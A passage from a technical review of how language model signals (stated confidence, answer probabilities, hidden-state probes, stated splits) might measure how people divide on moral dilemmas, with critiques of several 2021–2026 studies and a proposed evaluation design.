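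Wu and colleagues credit part of the improvement to the extra weight on contested items, but their formulas make this doubtful. The weight multiplies the score of every reply to an item by the same factor. The method then subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the factor. As published, the weight would do little beyond dropping items on which annotators were unanimous. The improvement from 0.192 to 0.181 may therefore be mostly chance or an effect of some other detail. The much larger gain from rewarding the shares doesn't depend on the weight.

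Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained stated confidence itself. Their model reads a text, decides for instance whether it is sarcastic, explains its decision and gives a confidence between 0.5 and 1. In the first phase it learns from explanations that GPT-4o wrote with the annotators' shares in view and that people then checked. Texts with high agreement count more toward learning the label, and texts with low agreement count more toward learning to explain the ambiguity. The second phase uses the same kind of reward training as Wu and colleagues. Part of the reward is for the explanation, and the rest is

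$$R = 1 - |p - q|$$

where $p$ is the share of annotators who chose a label and $q$ is the probability the model's answer implies for that label.

In Ruth's case, "acceptable, 0.55" would earn the full reward of 1 and "acceptable, 0.85" would earn 0.70. "Unacceptable, 0.55" implies a probability of 0.45 for "acceptable" and would earn 0.90. A hesitant verdict on the minority side would therefore earn more than a confident one on the majority side, which seems right for a case this close.

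The reward favours overconfidence when there are few annotators, just as absolute distance does when each case has a single judgment. These datasets have between three and six annotators per text. If 90% of people would choose a label, five annotators will all choose it 59% of the time, so the average reward is highest at a stated confidence of 1.0 rather than 0.9. Using a squared difference would avoid this.

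Lu and colleagues report that their method reduced overconfidence on borderline texts and brought the model's confidence closer to the annotators' shares, without making its labels less accurate. It also helped on subjective tasks other than the one the model had trained on. They tested sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, and Wu and colleagues tested sentence meaning and emotion, but neither group tested moral dilemmas. Offensiveness comes closest, since people who call a tweet offensive are often objecting to it morally, but a tweet is much shorter than a story about a moral dilemma, and judging it is simpler. The transfer between tasks suggests the training could work on dilemmas. The Scruples stories and the Moral Dilemma Dataset would supply the human shares needed to test this.

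If the training succeeded, it would change what the model's confidence means. Lu and colleagues' prompt asks for confidence in a judgment, based on the clarity and completeness of the evidence, but the reward trains the model to report how many annotators agreed. A model trained this way on moral cases would tell Ruth that it was 55% sure she had done nothing wrong. She might conclude that it needed more facts about the phone call, when it was predicting that 45 people in 100 would disagree. The same training applied to an explicit estimate of how people divide would produce the same numbers without this misunderstanding.

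## Probe margins as a measure of moral disagreement

Training determines a model's answer probability and stated confidence, but a researcher chooses what a probe learns to predict. The probe can learn from majority verdicts, single votes or the share of people who gave each verdict, and each choice can produce a different score for Ruth's case. Technical settings unrelated to ethics also change the score.

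### From hidden state to margin

The margin $s = w \cdot h + b$ depends on which hidden state $h$ the researcher uses. A model computes one for every token at every layer, so there are thousands of candidates. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) uses the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which can draw on the whole story. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) averages the hidden states of all the tokens. In a long story, averaging may dilute the effect of the one sentence that matters, such as the one where Ruth leaves out the late payments.

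Researchers often choose a layer by fitting a probe at each one and keeping the one that does best on validation items. On factual questions, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) got better results from averaged activations than from any single layer. The layer that best predicts the majority verdict may not be the one that best tracks how people split, so the validation items need the same kind of label as the final test.

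### Why the size of a margin is arbitrary

Multiplying all the probe's weights and its constant by ten would leave every story's verdict and rank unchanged, but would raise Ruth's margin from 0.20 to 2 and her probability from 0.55 to 0.88. Dividing them by ten instead would give Ruth a probability of 0.505 and the man with the charity box 0.40. The hidden states are the same in all three versions of the probe.

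The training settings fix the scale. A common recipe looks for the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the prediction error on story $i$. The first term penalises large weights, which is called regularization. A small $C$ gives the penalty more influence and pulls every probability toward 0.5. Xu and colleagues set $C$ to 0.01, a strong penalty. With $C = 1$, the same stories would get larger margins.

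Without a penalty on large weights, the weights may have no best scale. If some boundary puts every training story on the correct side, scaling up the weights always lowers the error and moves the probabilities toward 0 and 1, even for contested stories. This happens easily with small datasets, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any few dozen points, even if their labels are random. Each of Reblitz-Richardson's main probes has 2,049 parameters and 64 training examples. Training stopped after 50 passes through the data, and a different stopping point would have given margins of a different size.

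### Platt scaling

In 1999, John Platt proposed a remedy for another type of classifier whose scores have no natural scale. Platt scaling puts each margin through a logistic function with two adjustable numbers:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha s + \beta)}}$$

Temperature scaling is the special case in which $\beta$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is $1/T$. Suppose the raw probe assigns a probability of 0.98 to stories with margins near 4, but only 73% of them are labeled "acceptable". Setting $\alpha$ to 0.25 and $\beta$ to 0 turns a margin of 4 into 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. The same scaling lowers Ruth's probability to 0.51.

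*Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) shows that this correction is exactly right when the margins of acceptable and unacceptable stories form two bell curves with the same spread. If there are equally many of each, with averages of 2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 4, then $\alpha = (2 - (-2))/4^2 = 0.25$, as in the example. Moral stories may not fit this pattern, since the contested ones could form a third cluster near zero. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of such methods, warns that the S-shaped curve pushes probabilities away from the middle and can cause overconfidence. This is a particular problem here because contested stories should have probabilities near the middle.

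The researcher has to fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on stories the probe hasn't seen, because margins on the training stories are usually too extreme. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) describes how Platt also replaces the labels 1 and 0 with values slightly closer to 0.5. With 30 calibration stories of each kind, these are 0.97 and 0.03. This stops $\alpha$ from growing without limit if the margins separate the two kinds of calibration story perfectly.

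A calibration may also fail on a different kind of text. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes to tell sentences with moral content from neutral ones, then applied them to short narratives. The probes still ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 90% of pairs, but the cut-off between the two had moved. As classifiers, the probes for authority and loyalty did little better than chance. A margin of 0.20 may therefore mean different things for a one-line summary of Ruth's case and a long forum post about it.

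### Majority verdicts, single votes and shares

Even a well-calibrated probe trained on majority verdicts estimates the probability that the majority says "acceptable". In Ruth's case, 55% of a large population says so, which makes that probability nearly 1. An ideal probe would therefore give her case almost the same probability as the case of the woman who left dinner to look after her child.

The number of people who voted on each training story affects how close the ideal probability is to 1. The table shows what a probe would output for the four invented cases if it could compute each true share from the hidden state and were trained on majority verdicts from a given number of voters.

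| Case | People who say "acceptable" | 1 voter | 5 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loan | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ruth | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Diary | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When one randomly chosen voter labels each story, the probe's target equals, on average, the human share. This is why Tao and colleagues could calibrate as well with a single randomly chosen judgment per item as with the full distribution. Single votes are noisy, however, so the probe needs many more stories to learn the same thing. Polling more voters per story moves the target away from the share if the researcher keeps only the majority verdict.

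A probe trained on the shares themselves has the same target as one trained on single votes, but with less noise. For a story with human share $p$, its error is

$$\ell = -p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

which is smallest when the probe's probability $q$ equals $p$. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reviews work that trains models in this way on other language tasks.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, did something close to single-vote training in a different field. Their models judged which of two chatbot answers was better, and a linear probe on the last token estimated the chance that the verdict was right. For about 10,200 of the answer pairs, "right" meant matching a human preference. If each preference came from one person, a well-calibrated probability of 0.6 would mean that about 60% of people agree with the verdict, at least on average over similar pairs.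 For all eight models tested, the probe's calibration error was higher on RewardBench, a dataset of answer pairs on which the models were more often right, than on data like its training data. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probe's estimates being too cautious.

### When a majority-trained margin can still follow the split

Most moral probes learn from one label per story, but their margins could still track disagreement if moral cases lay along a single line from clearly wrong to clearly fine and people differed only in where they drew the boundary. The share of people who say "acceptable" would then be the share whose boundary lies below the case. If the boundaries follow a bell curve, Ruth's case sits 0.13 standard deviations above the average boundary, which corresponds to 55% of people saying "acceptable".

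Suppose a probe estimates each case's position on this line with some error. When the estimate is close to the average boundary, the majority could be on either side, so the probe's probability stays near 0.5. If its typical error is as large as the spread of people's boundaries, it gives Ruth about 0.55. If its error is a tenth of that, it gives her about 0.90. A more accurate probe would therefore be a worse measure of the split, although it would rank the cases at least as well. A researcher with human shares for a few hundred cases could then recalibrate the margins.

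Representing real disagreement may require more than one dimension, because a case can score highly on two values at once, such as kindness and honesty. Lourie and colleagues tested whether a few underlying dimensions could explain how crowd workers chose between pairs of unethical actions. Their linear model left most of the variation unexplained, but they had paired the actions at random, which makes any underlying structure harder to find.

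A small margin can also have causes other than disagreement, such as an unfamiliar topic or a story with no moral content. Everyone agrees that buying brown shoes is acceptable, but a probe might score a story about it near zero because nothing in the story strongly suggests that the act is right or wrong.

### A moral direction scored against human shares

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, compared a graded score from BERT's internal representations with the share of people who approved of an action. They gave BERT questions such as "Should I lie?", built from verbs they had chosen as positive, neutral or negative, and found the direction along which the resulting representations varied most. A phrase's moral score is its position along this direction. They didn't use the human approval shares to compute the score,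 but the choice of verbs mattered, because with random verbs the correlation with human answers was moderate at best.

They asked 29 students and 234 crowd workers 117 questions. The scores correlated with the balance of "yes" and "no" answers at 0.78 for one group and 0.79 for the other, which is high for a measure that was not fitted to the answers. But a score can reach such a correlation just by separating actions nearly everyone approves of from those nearly everyone condemns. Here are some of their published examples, with their scaled human results converted to approximate percentages.

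| Action | Model's score (−1 to 1) | Students who said "yes" | Crowd workers who said "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 0.1 | 90% | 95% |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 90% | 95% |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 50% | 90% |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | 15% | 50% |
| Having a gun to hunt animals | −0.6 | 45% | 30% |
| Killing people | −1.0 | 0% | 10% |

The model's score was close to neutral for helping old people, which almost everyone approved of. It was strongly negative for keeping a gun for self-defence, which split the crowd workers evenly. The crowd workers' answers are also very noisy, since about a tenth of the workers said "yes" to killing people.

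The paper prints 26 examples, enough for a rough check. Across them, the model's scores correlate with the crowd workers' answers at about 0.85. But a measure of disagreement also has to show how lopsided opinion is. The model score's distance from zero correlates with the human score's distance from zero at only about −0.1 for the crowd workers and 0.2 for the students. So in these examples the direction separates approved actions from condemned ones, but the size of the score is almost unrelated to how much people agree. The examples include few contested actions and the phrases are much shorter than Ruth's story, so a newer model might do better on full dilemmas.

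### What a share-trained probe might learn

No published work seems to have tested a probe trained on how people split on moral dilemmas. Other work suggests that such a probe might succeed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), linear probes predicted how difficult questions are for people about as well as small neural networks did, so a simple probe can read at least one graded human measure from hidden states.

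Success would be hard to interpret, however, because hidden states also encode a text's topic, length and style. Suppose forum posts about wedding guest lists usually divide commenters and posts about stolen food usually don't. A probe trained on vote shares could learn that the word "wedding" predicts a close vote, and it would then score well on new posts from the same forum even if the model had not weighed the two sides. That could be enough for forecasting disagreement, but it wouldn't show that the model represents disagreement.

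Several checks can help show what a probe has learned. Training a classifier on word counts alone shows how much of the result vocabulary can explain. Leaving whole topics out of the training data prevents the probe from relying on them. Rewording the test stories should change little if the probe responds to their moral content. If the probe is trained on forum votes, testing it on splits in a survey panel's answers shows whether it has learned more than the habits of one community.

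### Two ethical probes in conflict

Xu and colleagues tried to find moral conflict inside a model without using the shares of people who gave each answer. They used scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark with five parts: deontology (rules), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue (character), justice (fairness) and commonsense morality (intuition). They trained separate probes for each part on six models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe for virtue reached 95% accuracy and the best for utilitarianism reached 84%.

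They then tested each probe on the other parts of the benchmark. In the same model, the deontology probe was right on 67% of the virtue scenarios, while the commonsense probe scored 51% on justice, about chance. The probes' confidence stayed high even when they failed, and their calibration error on unfamiliar parts of the benchmark could exceed 0.4. For a probe at chance accuracy, an error that large means an average confidence above 0.9. A large margin on a new kind of moral case is therefore no evidence that the case is settled.

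The conflict score combines the deontology probe's probability $p_d$ with the utilitarianism probe's probability $p_u$:

$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u), \qquad c = 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

Here $c$ measures how far each probability is from 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a man keeps a promise to meet a friend and doesn't drive his neighbour to the doctor. If $p_d = 0.9$ and $p_u = 0.2$, the probabilities differ by 0.7, the two values of $c$ are 0.8 and 0.6, and the conflict score is $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$.

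The score is high only when both probes are confident, so a story that gets 0.55 from one and 0.45 from the other scores 0.01. The score can also be positive when both probes favour the same answer. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70 score 0.10, while 0.60 and 0.40, which favour opposite answers, score 0.04.

To see whether conflict affects behaviour, Xu and colleagues selected scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of conflict scores. They had three of the models answer each scenario ten times at temperature 1.2, and calculated the entropy of the ten choices.

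| Model | Scenarios analysed | Correlation between conflict and choice entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 200 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62 | 0.32 |

The correlations are similar across the three models, but conflict accounts for only 8% to 13% of the variation in entropy. Leaving out the middle half of the scenarios probably makes the link look stronger than it is. For Mistral and Llama, the researchers kept only 62 of the 200 selected scenarios after removing those without usable choices. This is puzzling, because they report that fewer than 5% of replies lacked a clear choice.

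Subtracting one probe's probability from the other's also compares answers to different questions. According to the paper's appendix, each utilitarian prompt contains two scenarios, and the label is 1 if the more pleasant one is option A, while each deontology prompt asks whether a single scenario should occur. Part of the "conflict" may therefore come from the position of the options.

Xu and colleagues' later checks increase this concern. When they reworded scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly, so the probes rely partly on the wording of the benchmark. Pushing the hidden states along the probes' directions while the model was answering changed its preference for option A or B but didn't improve its ethical accuracy. They also warn that harder scenarios might raise both the conflict score and the entropy, and they haven't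 controlled for difficulty.

Even if the link survived all these checks, it would be a link to entropy over ten replies, which measures how much one model's answers vary. The experiment includes no data on how people split over the scenarios. Deng and colleagues found only a low correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement on everyday dilemmas, so model uncertainty can't stand in for human disagreement. The idea behind the score is still worth testing on human splits. If some people judge Ruth by the rule against misleading others and some by what happened to Tom, two probes that captured those ways of judging might disagree on the same cases as people do.

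### Do models represent "moral tension itself"?

Reblitz-Richardson makes a stronger claim, concluding in the abstract that a model "represents moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment." The evidence comes from three OLMo base models and covers six categories of moral concern from Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

For each category, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones and treated its weights as a direction in the space of hidden states. Reblitz-Richardson then used 300 short dilemmas written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of categories. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson trained another probe to distinguish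 its dilemmas from neutral text.

If a care–authority dilemma were only a mixture of care and authority, its direction would lie entirely in the plane spanned by the care and authority directions. In the smallest model, on average only 11.8% of a dilemma direction's variance lay in the matching plane, compared with 4.4% for planes from unrelated categories. The two categories contributed about equally to the 11.8%. Dilemmas that shared a category also had more similar directions than dilemmas that did not (0.27 against 0.20, where 1 means identical).

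These results support the modest conclusion that a model's representation of a dilemma reflects which values are at stake. They give much less support to the claim about tension. The probes learned to separate dilemmas from neutral text, and a probe can do that by detecting any morally charged story, including one in which a nurse simply steals painkillers. The training did not require the probes to distinguish a conflict between two values from a plain wrong.

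The balanced contributions don't show that the model has left the dilemma unresolved either. A story about a nurse, a dying patient and a broken protocol involves both care and authority, so both directions should appear even in a model that would confidently answer that the nurse did right. The study didn't collect verdicts from the models, and a direction that separates dilemmas from neutral text wouldn't reveal them.

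The remaining 88% of the variance is the main evidence for something beyond the separate values, but the paper gives two explanations for it. It may capture features of the conflict, such as the framing of a trade-off, or it may reflect a difference in style, because the category directions come from plain statements and the dilemmas are small narratives. One analysis supports the stylistic explanation. The dilemma directions formed a separate cluster from the category directions, but the separation vanished when Reblitz-Richardson kept only the part of each direction that the six categories could explain.

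Noise probably also accounts for some of the 88%, since each dilemma probe was trained on only 16 pairs of texts. The paper counts a direction as stable if its average similarity to versions computed from resampled data is above 0.7, but two directions with a similarity of 0.7 share only about half their variance.

Related work on moral directions leaves out contested cases. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, built directions for five moral foundations in 14 models and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They kept only posts to which annotators had confidently assigned a single label. Pushing hidden states along these directions shifted the models' answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the push in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. But the labels record which foundation a post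 is about, such as fairness or loyalty, not whether its author did anything wrong. Two people can agree that Ruth's case is about loyalty to Tom and still disagree about whether she should have mentioned the late payments.

A fairer test of the claim about tension would compare versions of the same story that differ only in whether the values conflict. In one version, the next landlord asks Ruth whether Tom was a good tenant. In the other, he asks only whether Tom was noisy, so Ruth misleads nobody by leaving out the late payments. If a direction represents tension, the first version should score higher on it, and human verdicts on that version should also be more evenly split.

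## What side-by-side comparisons of the signals show

Researchers have compared these signals on hate speech, survey opinions, trivia, mathematics and news forecasts. The subjective tasks are most like Ruth's case, because more than one answer can be reasonable and the researchers know how people's answers were split.

Ni and colleagues compared stated splits with repeated sampling. For stated splits, the model wrote what proportion of annotators would say "yes". For repeated sampling, it answered ten times and the researchers used the share of "yes" answers. The annotators had judged online posts for hate speech or emotion, and chatbot replies for helpfulness. The researchers made 120 of these comparisons, covering four model sizes, three reasoning settings and five datasets, with and without worked examples.

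| Measure | Pairings in which the stated split did better |
|---|---|
| Variance correlation, random items | 95.0% |
| Mean distance from the annotators, random items | 92.5% |
| Mean distance from the annotators, most divisive items | 98.3% |
| Agreement with the majority label (F1), random items | 28.3% |

The two prompts asked different questions, which probably explains much of this. The sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that correctly estimated that 60 of 100 annotators would say "yes" should therefore answer "yes" all ten times, giving a sampled share of 100%. The temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7 further concentrated the samples on the model's most probable answer. Ni and colleagues therefore showed that researchers who want the split should ask the model for it. They didn't test a model's own verdicts at a temperature of 1, which is how Russo and colleagues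 sampled verdicts on moral dilemmas.

Stated splits were also inaccurate. On the most divisive items, the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators, so answering 0.5 every time would have been off by at most 0.17. The stated splits, averaged over model sizes, were off by 0.19 to 0.29. On the random items, the average correlation between predicted and actual disagreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.42, depending on the dataset and prompt.

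On divisive items, models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a model with this training disagreed with its counterpart. In 85% of them, the reinforcement-trained model focused on the annotation guidelines, as if every annotator would apply them the same way, while the other considered people's different backgrounds. A model with this training might estimate that nearly everyone agrees about Ruth because it has found a rule that settles her case.

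### Stated splits for opinions and sampled answers for facts

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025) compared three ways of getting a distribution of opinions from a model: reading its answer probabilities, having it write a sequence of simulated answers, and asking it for the split. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) report that asking for the split worked best in that comparison, and they used that method in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, their study of 144 questions from the World Values Survey.

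That study also tested whether prompting can bring a stated split closer to the answers of a particular population. The models' estimates had an average similarity of 0.812 to Chinese respondents' answers, where 1 is a perfect match. The average rose to 0.836 when the prompt told the models to answer as someone from China, and to 0.877 when the prompt was in Chinese and included five examples of real answer distributions.

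On questions with right answers, sampling measures a model's confidence better than asking the model to state it. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested four measures of confidence on 685,000 long answers that up to 20 models gave to science and mathematics questions. The measures included the model's stated confidence and the share of ten sampled answers that reached the same conclusion. Only the sampled share was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values and, in the instruction-tuned models, showed no correlation with accuracy.

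This doesn't contradict the results on subjective tasks, because Müller and colleagues measured confidence in the model's own answer, while Ni and colleagues asked what a group of people would say. A finding that stated confidence is uninformative on moral dilemmas is therefore weak evidence about how informative stated splits are.

### Probes against stated confidence

Comparisons that include a probe come mostly from tasks where each answer is right or wrong. They usually report calibration error and AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rescaling a signal without changing the order of the items can change its calibration error but not its AUROC.

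| Task and model | Calibration error: probe | Calibration error: stated confidence | AUROC: probe | AUROC: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News forecasts, 8B forecasting model | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| News forecasts, GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| News forecasts, GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Questions about entities, Qwen3-14B | 0.014 | 0.529 | 0.913 | 0.812 |
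| Open-ended factual questions, Qwen3-14B | 0.078 | 0.436 | 0.826 | 0.705 |

The first three rows come from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* and the last two from *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The probe had the lower calibration error in every row, but in the first row the two signals were equally good at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. (The 0.756 is the probe's, going by the order in which the paper lists the two values.) The probe's whole advantage in that row could therefore come from the scale of the stated numbers, and a simple correction to them might remove it.

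The probe had learned from tens of thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, while the researchers used the model's stated confidence without that correction. They also trained 756 candidate probes, covering 36 layers, three ways of combining tokens and seven places to stop reading. They seem to have picked the best one by its scores on the same 3,020 forecasts that appear in the table. This favours the probe, but it can't fully explain its advantage, because the probe also had lower calibration error on two other sets of news questions (0.064 against 0.089, and 0.140 against 0.178).

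A probe can also benefit from reading the model's written reasoning, where GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer. When the researchers kept only the 423 of 2,960 forecasts with no drafted answer in the reasoning and a usable stated confidence, the probe's lead in AUROC shrank from about 0.10 to 0.055, which could be due to chance. GLM-4.5-Air's probe kept a clear lead after a similar check.

One experiment on competition mathematics recalibrated the stated confidence of a Qwen3-8B model that had already been trained to state calibrated confidence. The probe separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best other signal. But the recalibrated stated confidence had the lower calibration error, 0.125 against 0.143. Anyone claiming that probes are better calibrated should therefore report whether the other signals were also fitted to labels.

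### What the probe's advantage consists of

Xi and colleagues tested two reasoning models on four sets of factual questions. The probe beat stated confidence in all 24 comparisons of calibration error, AUROC and Brier score. It was trained on only one of the four sets, so its advantage did not depend on being trained on the same kind of question.

The probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer. It was much weaker at picking out the right answers when a model had given both right and wrong answers to the same question, with an AUROC of only about 0.65. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as taking the model's most frequent answer.

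This limitation may not matter much for moral disagreement. How people split is a property of the case, so a signal needs to distinguish Ruth's case from the diary reader's, not one reply about Ruth from another. But a property of the case is easier to guess from the subject matter, and the probes may partly have learned that questions about obscure people are hard.

Training can also narrow the gap between the signals. Xi and colleagues had their probe score the model's own answers, replaced the confidence stated in each answer with the probe's score, and fine-tuned a base model on the edited text. In one example, the model had wrongly named York, instead of Glasgow, as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, and the edit lowered its stated confidence from 85 to 66. After this training, the calibration error of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on the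 kind of question used in training, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other factual questions.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* trained a predictor to estimate, from the model's hidden state before it answers, the score that a probe would give after the answer. The predictor recovered much of the later probe's improvement in calibration, which suggests that much of the useful information is present before the model answers. The study's probes also had lower calibration errors than stated confidence, by about 0.17 on factual questions and 0.18 on logic puzzles, but by only 0.06 on mathematics.

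If a probe could estimate how people split on a moral question, the same kind of training might teach a model to state its estimates. Poor stated estimates would then reflect how developers had trained that model, and the next release might give better ones.

### Accuracy and stated confidence as separate directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, investigated why probes and stated confidence differ. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they trained one probe to predict how often the model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it states. Both probes worked, but in Qwen2.5-7B their directions in the space of hidden states had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

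They conclude that the model represents its chance of being right but doesn't use this information when it writes a confidence score. If the same were true of moral cases, a model might represent that people are divided about Ruth and still write 85%, because a separate process produces the score.

A right angle between two probes is limited evidence that their signals are separate, because almost any two unrelated directions are close to a right angle in a space with thousands of dimensions. Probes with weights at right angles can also give correlated scores, because the numbers in a hidden state tend to vary together. Miao and Ungar's second method, which compared average hidden states for high and low values, gave different results. The two directions had a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it rated its confidence and solved the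 problem in the same reply. The relationship between the signals therefore depends on the prompt and on how the researcher finds the directions.

They also tried to correct the stated numbers by shifting the model's hidden states until its stated confidence matched the probe's estimate.

| Model | Calibration error: answer probability | Calibration error: stated confidence | Calibration error: stated confidence after the shift |
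|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The prompt told the model to show its work on these mathematics problems before answering. That may explain the very large errors in the first column, since an answer given after written reasoning mostly repeats the conclusion of that reasoning. The corrected numbers, by contrast, come from a probe that was trained on labelled problems and calibrated on a separate set.

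### Which decisions each signal predicts

A model's answer probability can also predict whether it will abstain. Kumaran and colleagues gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options, then asked them again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. When its first-round answer probability, softened by temperature scaling, was 0.1 higher, it was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain. At a probability of 0.77, it was as likely to answer as to abstain.

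Stated confidence, collected with a separate prompt, also predicted abstention in all the models analysed, even after accounting for answer probability. However, it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Xi and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Kumaran alone, which found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer far better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

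On this reading, the "85%" in Ruth's case would mostly indicate that the model is ready to give a verdict. The trolley-problem ratings from Dasdan and colleagues fit this, since they tended to be lower when the reply gave no verdict. A developer might use stated confidence to predict which questions a chatbot will answer bluntly, but that doesn't make it a better estimate of how many people would disagree with the answer.

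Kumaran and colleagues also added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. Abstention ranged from 66.5% at the low-confidence end to 7.0% at the high-confidence end, so the direction influences whether the model answers. Nobody seems to have tested whether a similar direction makes a model present both sides of a moral case.

### Why these results may not carry over to moral cases

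A trivia answer is right or wrong, and enough correct information should move a good forecaster's confidence towards 0 or 1. But in Ruth's case, someone who knew everything about the phone call, the late payments and the 100 respondents would still report a split of 55 to 45, and that split doesn't make either verdict correct.

Suppose a researcher labels each of the four invented cases with the verdict of one randomly chosen person, and counts the majority verdict as right when that person agrees with it. An exact copy of the human split would then have an AUROC of only about 0.75, because people in the minority would often make a good estimate look wrong. The invented answer probability would also score 0.75 because it ranks the cases in the same order, even though it gives 0.95 for Ruth. This is the highest possible AUROC on these four cases, whereas 0.75 on trivia would leave a lot of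 room for improvement.

Labels are also much easier to get for factual questions than for moral disagreement. Xi and colleagues trained their probes on 10,000 trivia questions that another model could grade. Measuring how people split on a moral case takes dozens of people per case, and the Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 cases. Probes have shown their advantage where labels are plentiful, but a model can state a split without any labeled training data.

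Ni and colleagues trained two small text classifiers on thousands of items with several human judgments each. Whether the classifiers beat prompted models depended on the task. On the hate speech data, one classifier reached a variance correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best prompted model. On the chatbot replies, neither classifier exceeded 0.02, while the best prompted model reached 0.23.

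### A fair test

No published study appears to have compared all the signals on moral dilemmas with counted human verdicts, although the data for such a comparison already exist. Deng and colleagues and Russo and colleagues had data on how people's verdicts split but used no probe. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan used probes but had no such data.

A researcher could take an open model and the 1,618 dilemmas, and record four signals for each one:

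- the hidden state at the end of the story, for the probe
- the answer probability, averaged over both orders of the letters
- the stated confidence, converted to a probability of "acceptable"
- the stated split, with a prompt that names the population whose verdicts are in the data

The next step is to sort the dilemmas by topic, such as weddings, money or flatmates, and test every signal on topics it had no labels for. If the topics are split into five groups and each group serves once as the test set, every dilemma contributes to the result. The standard error of a weak rank correlation would be about 0.025, compared with about 0.09 for the 120 test dilemmas Deng and colleagues used. The researcher should choose the probe's layer using only the training topics.

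Every signal should get the same labelled dilemmas. The probe uses them to learn its weights, and the other three use them to fit the two numbers of Platt scaling. The test would be worth repeating with 50, 200 and about 1,300 labelled dilemmas. Fitting two numbers takes little data, so the output signals would probably stop improving early, while a probe with thousands of weights should continue to improve. A test at a single size would not show whether the signal that performs best with 50 labels also performs best with 1,300, and it might not.

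The test also needs baselines that use only the text. One is the classifier on word counts. A small language model trained on the same splits would be harder to beat, since it may itself represent something about moral disagreement.

Noise in the human verdicts limits how well any signal can score. With 32 verdicts per dilemma, a perfect signal would differ from the observed shares by about 0.055 on average over this dataset, while always answering 0.5 would give an average difference of about 0.25. A signal's error can be judged against these two figures. For rank correlation, the researcher can estimate the limit by splitting each dilemma's commenters into two random halves and measuring how well the halves agree on which dilemmas are most divisive. This estimate needs an upward adjustment because each half has only 16 verdicts.

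The researcher should report the squared distance and the rank correlation between the signal's variance and the human variance, first for the forum's verdicts and then for a survey panel's answers to some of the same dilemmas.

The result would favour the probe most clearly if it beat both the recalibrated output signals and the text baselines on new topics, by both measures and with few labels. That would support the idea that hidden states contain information about disagreement that the outputs lose. If the probe beat the outputs but only tied with the text baseline, the value would lie in the labelled splits, and a developer could use the small classifier without using the large model's internals.

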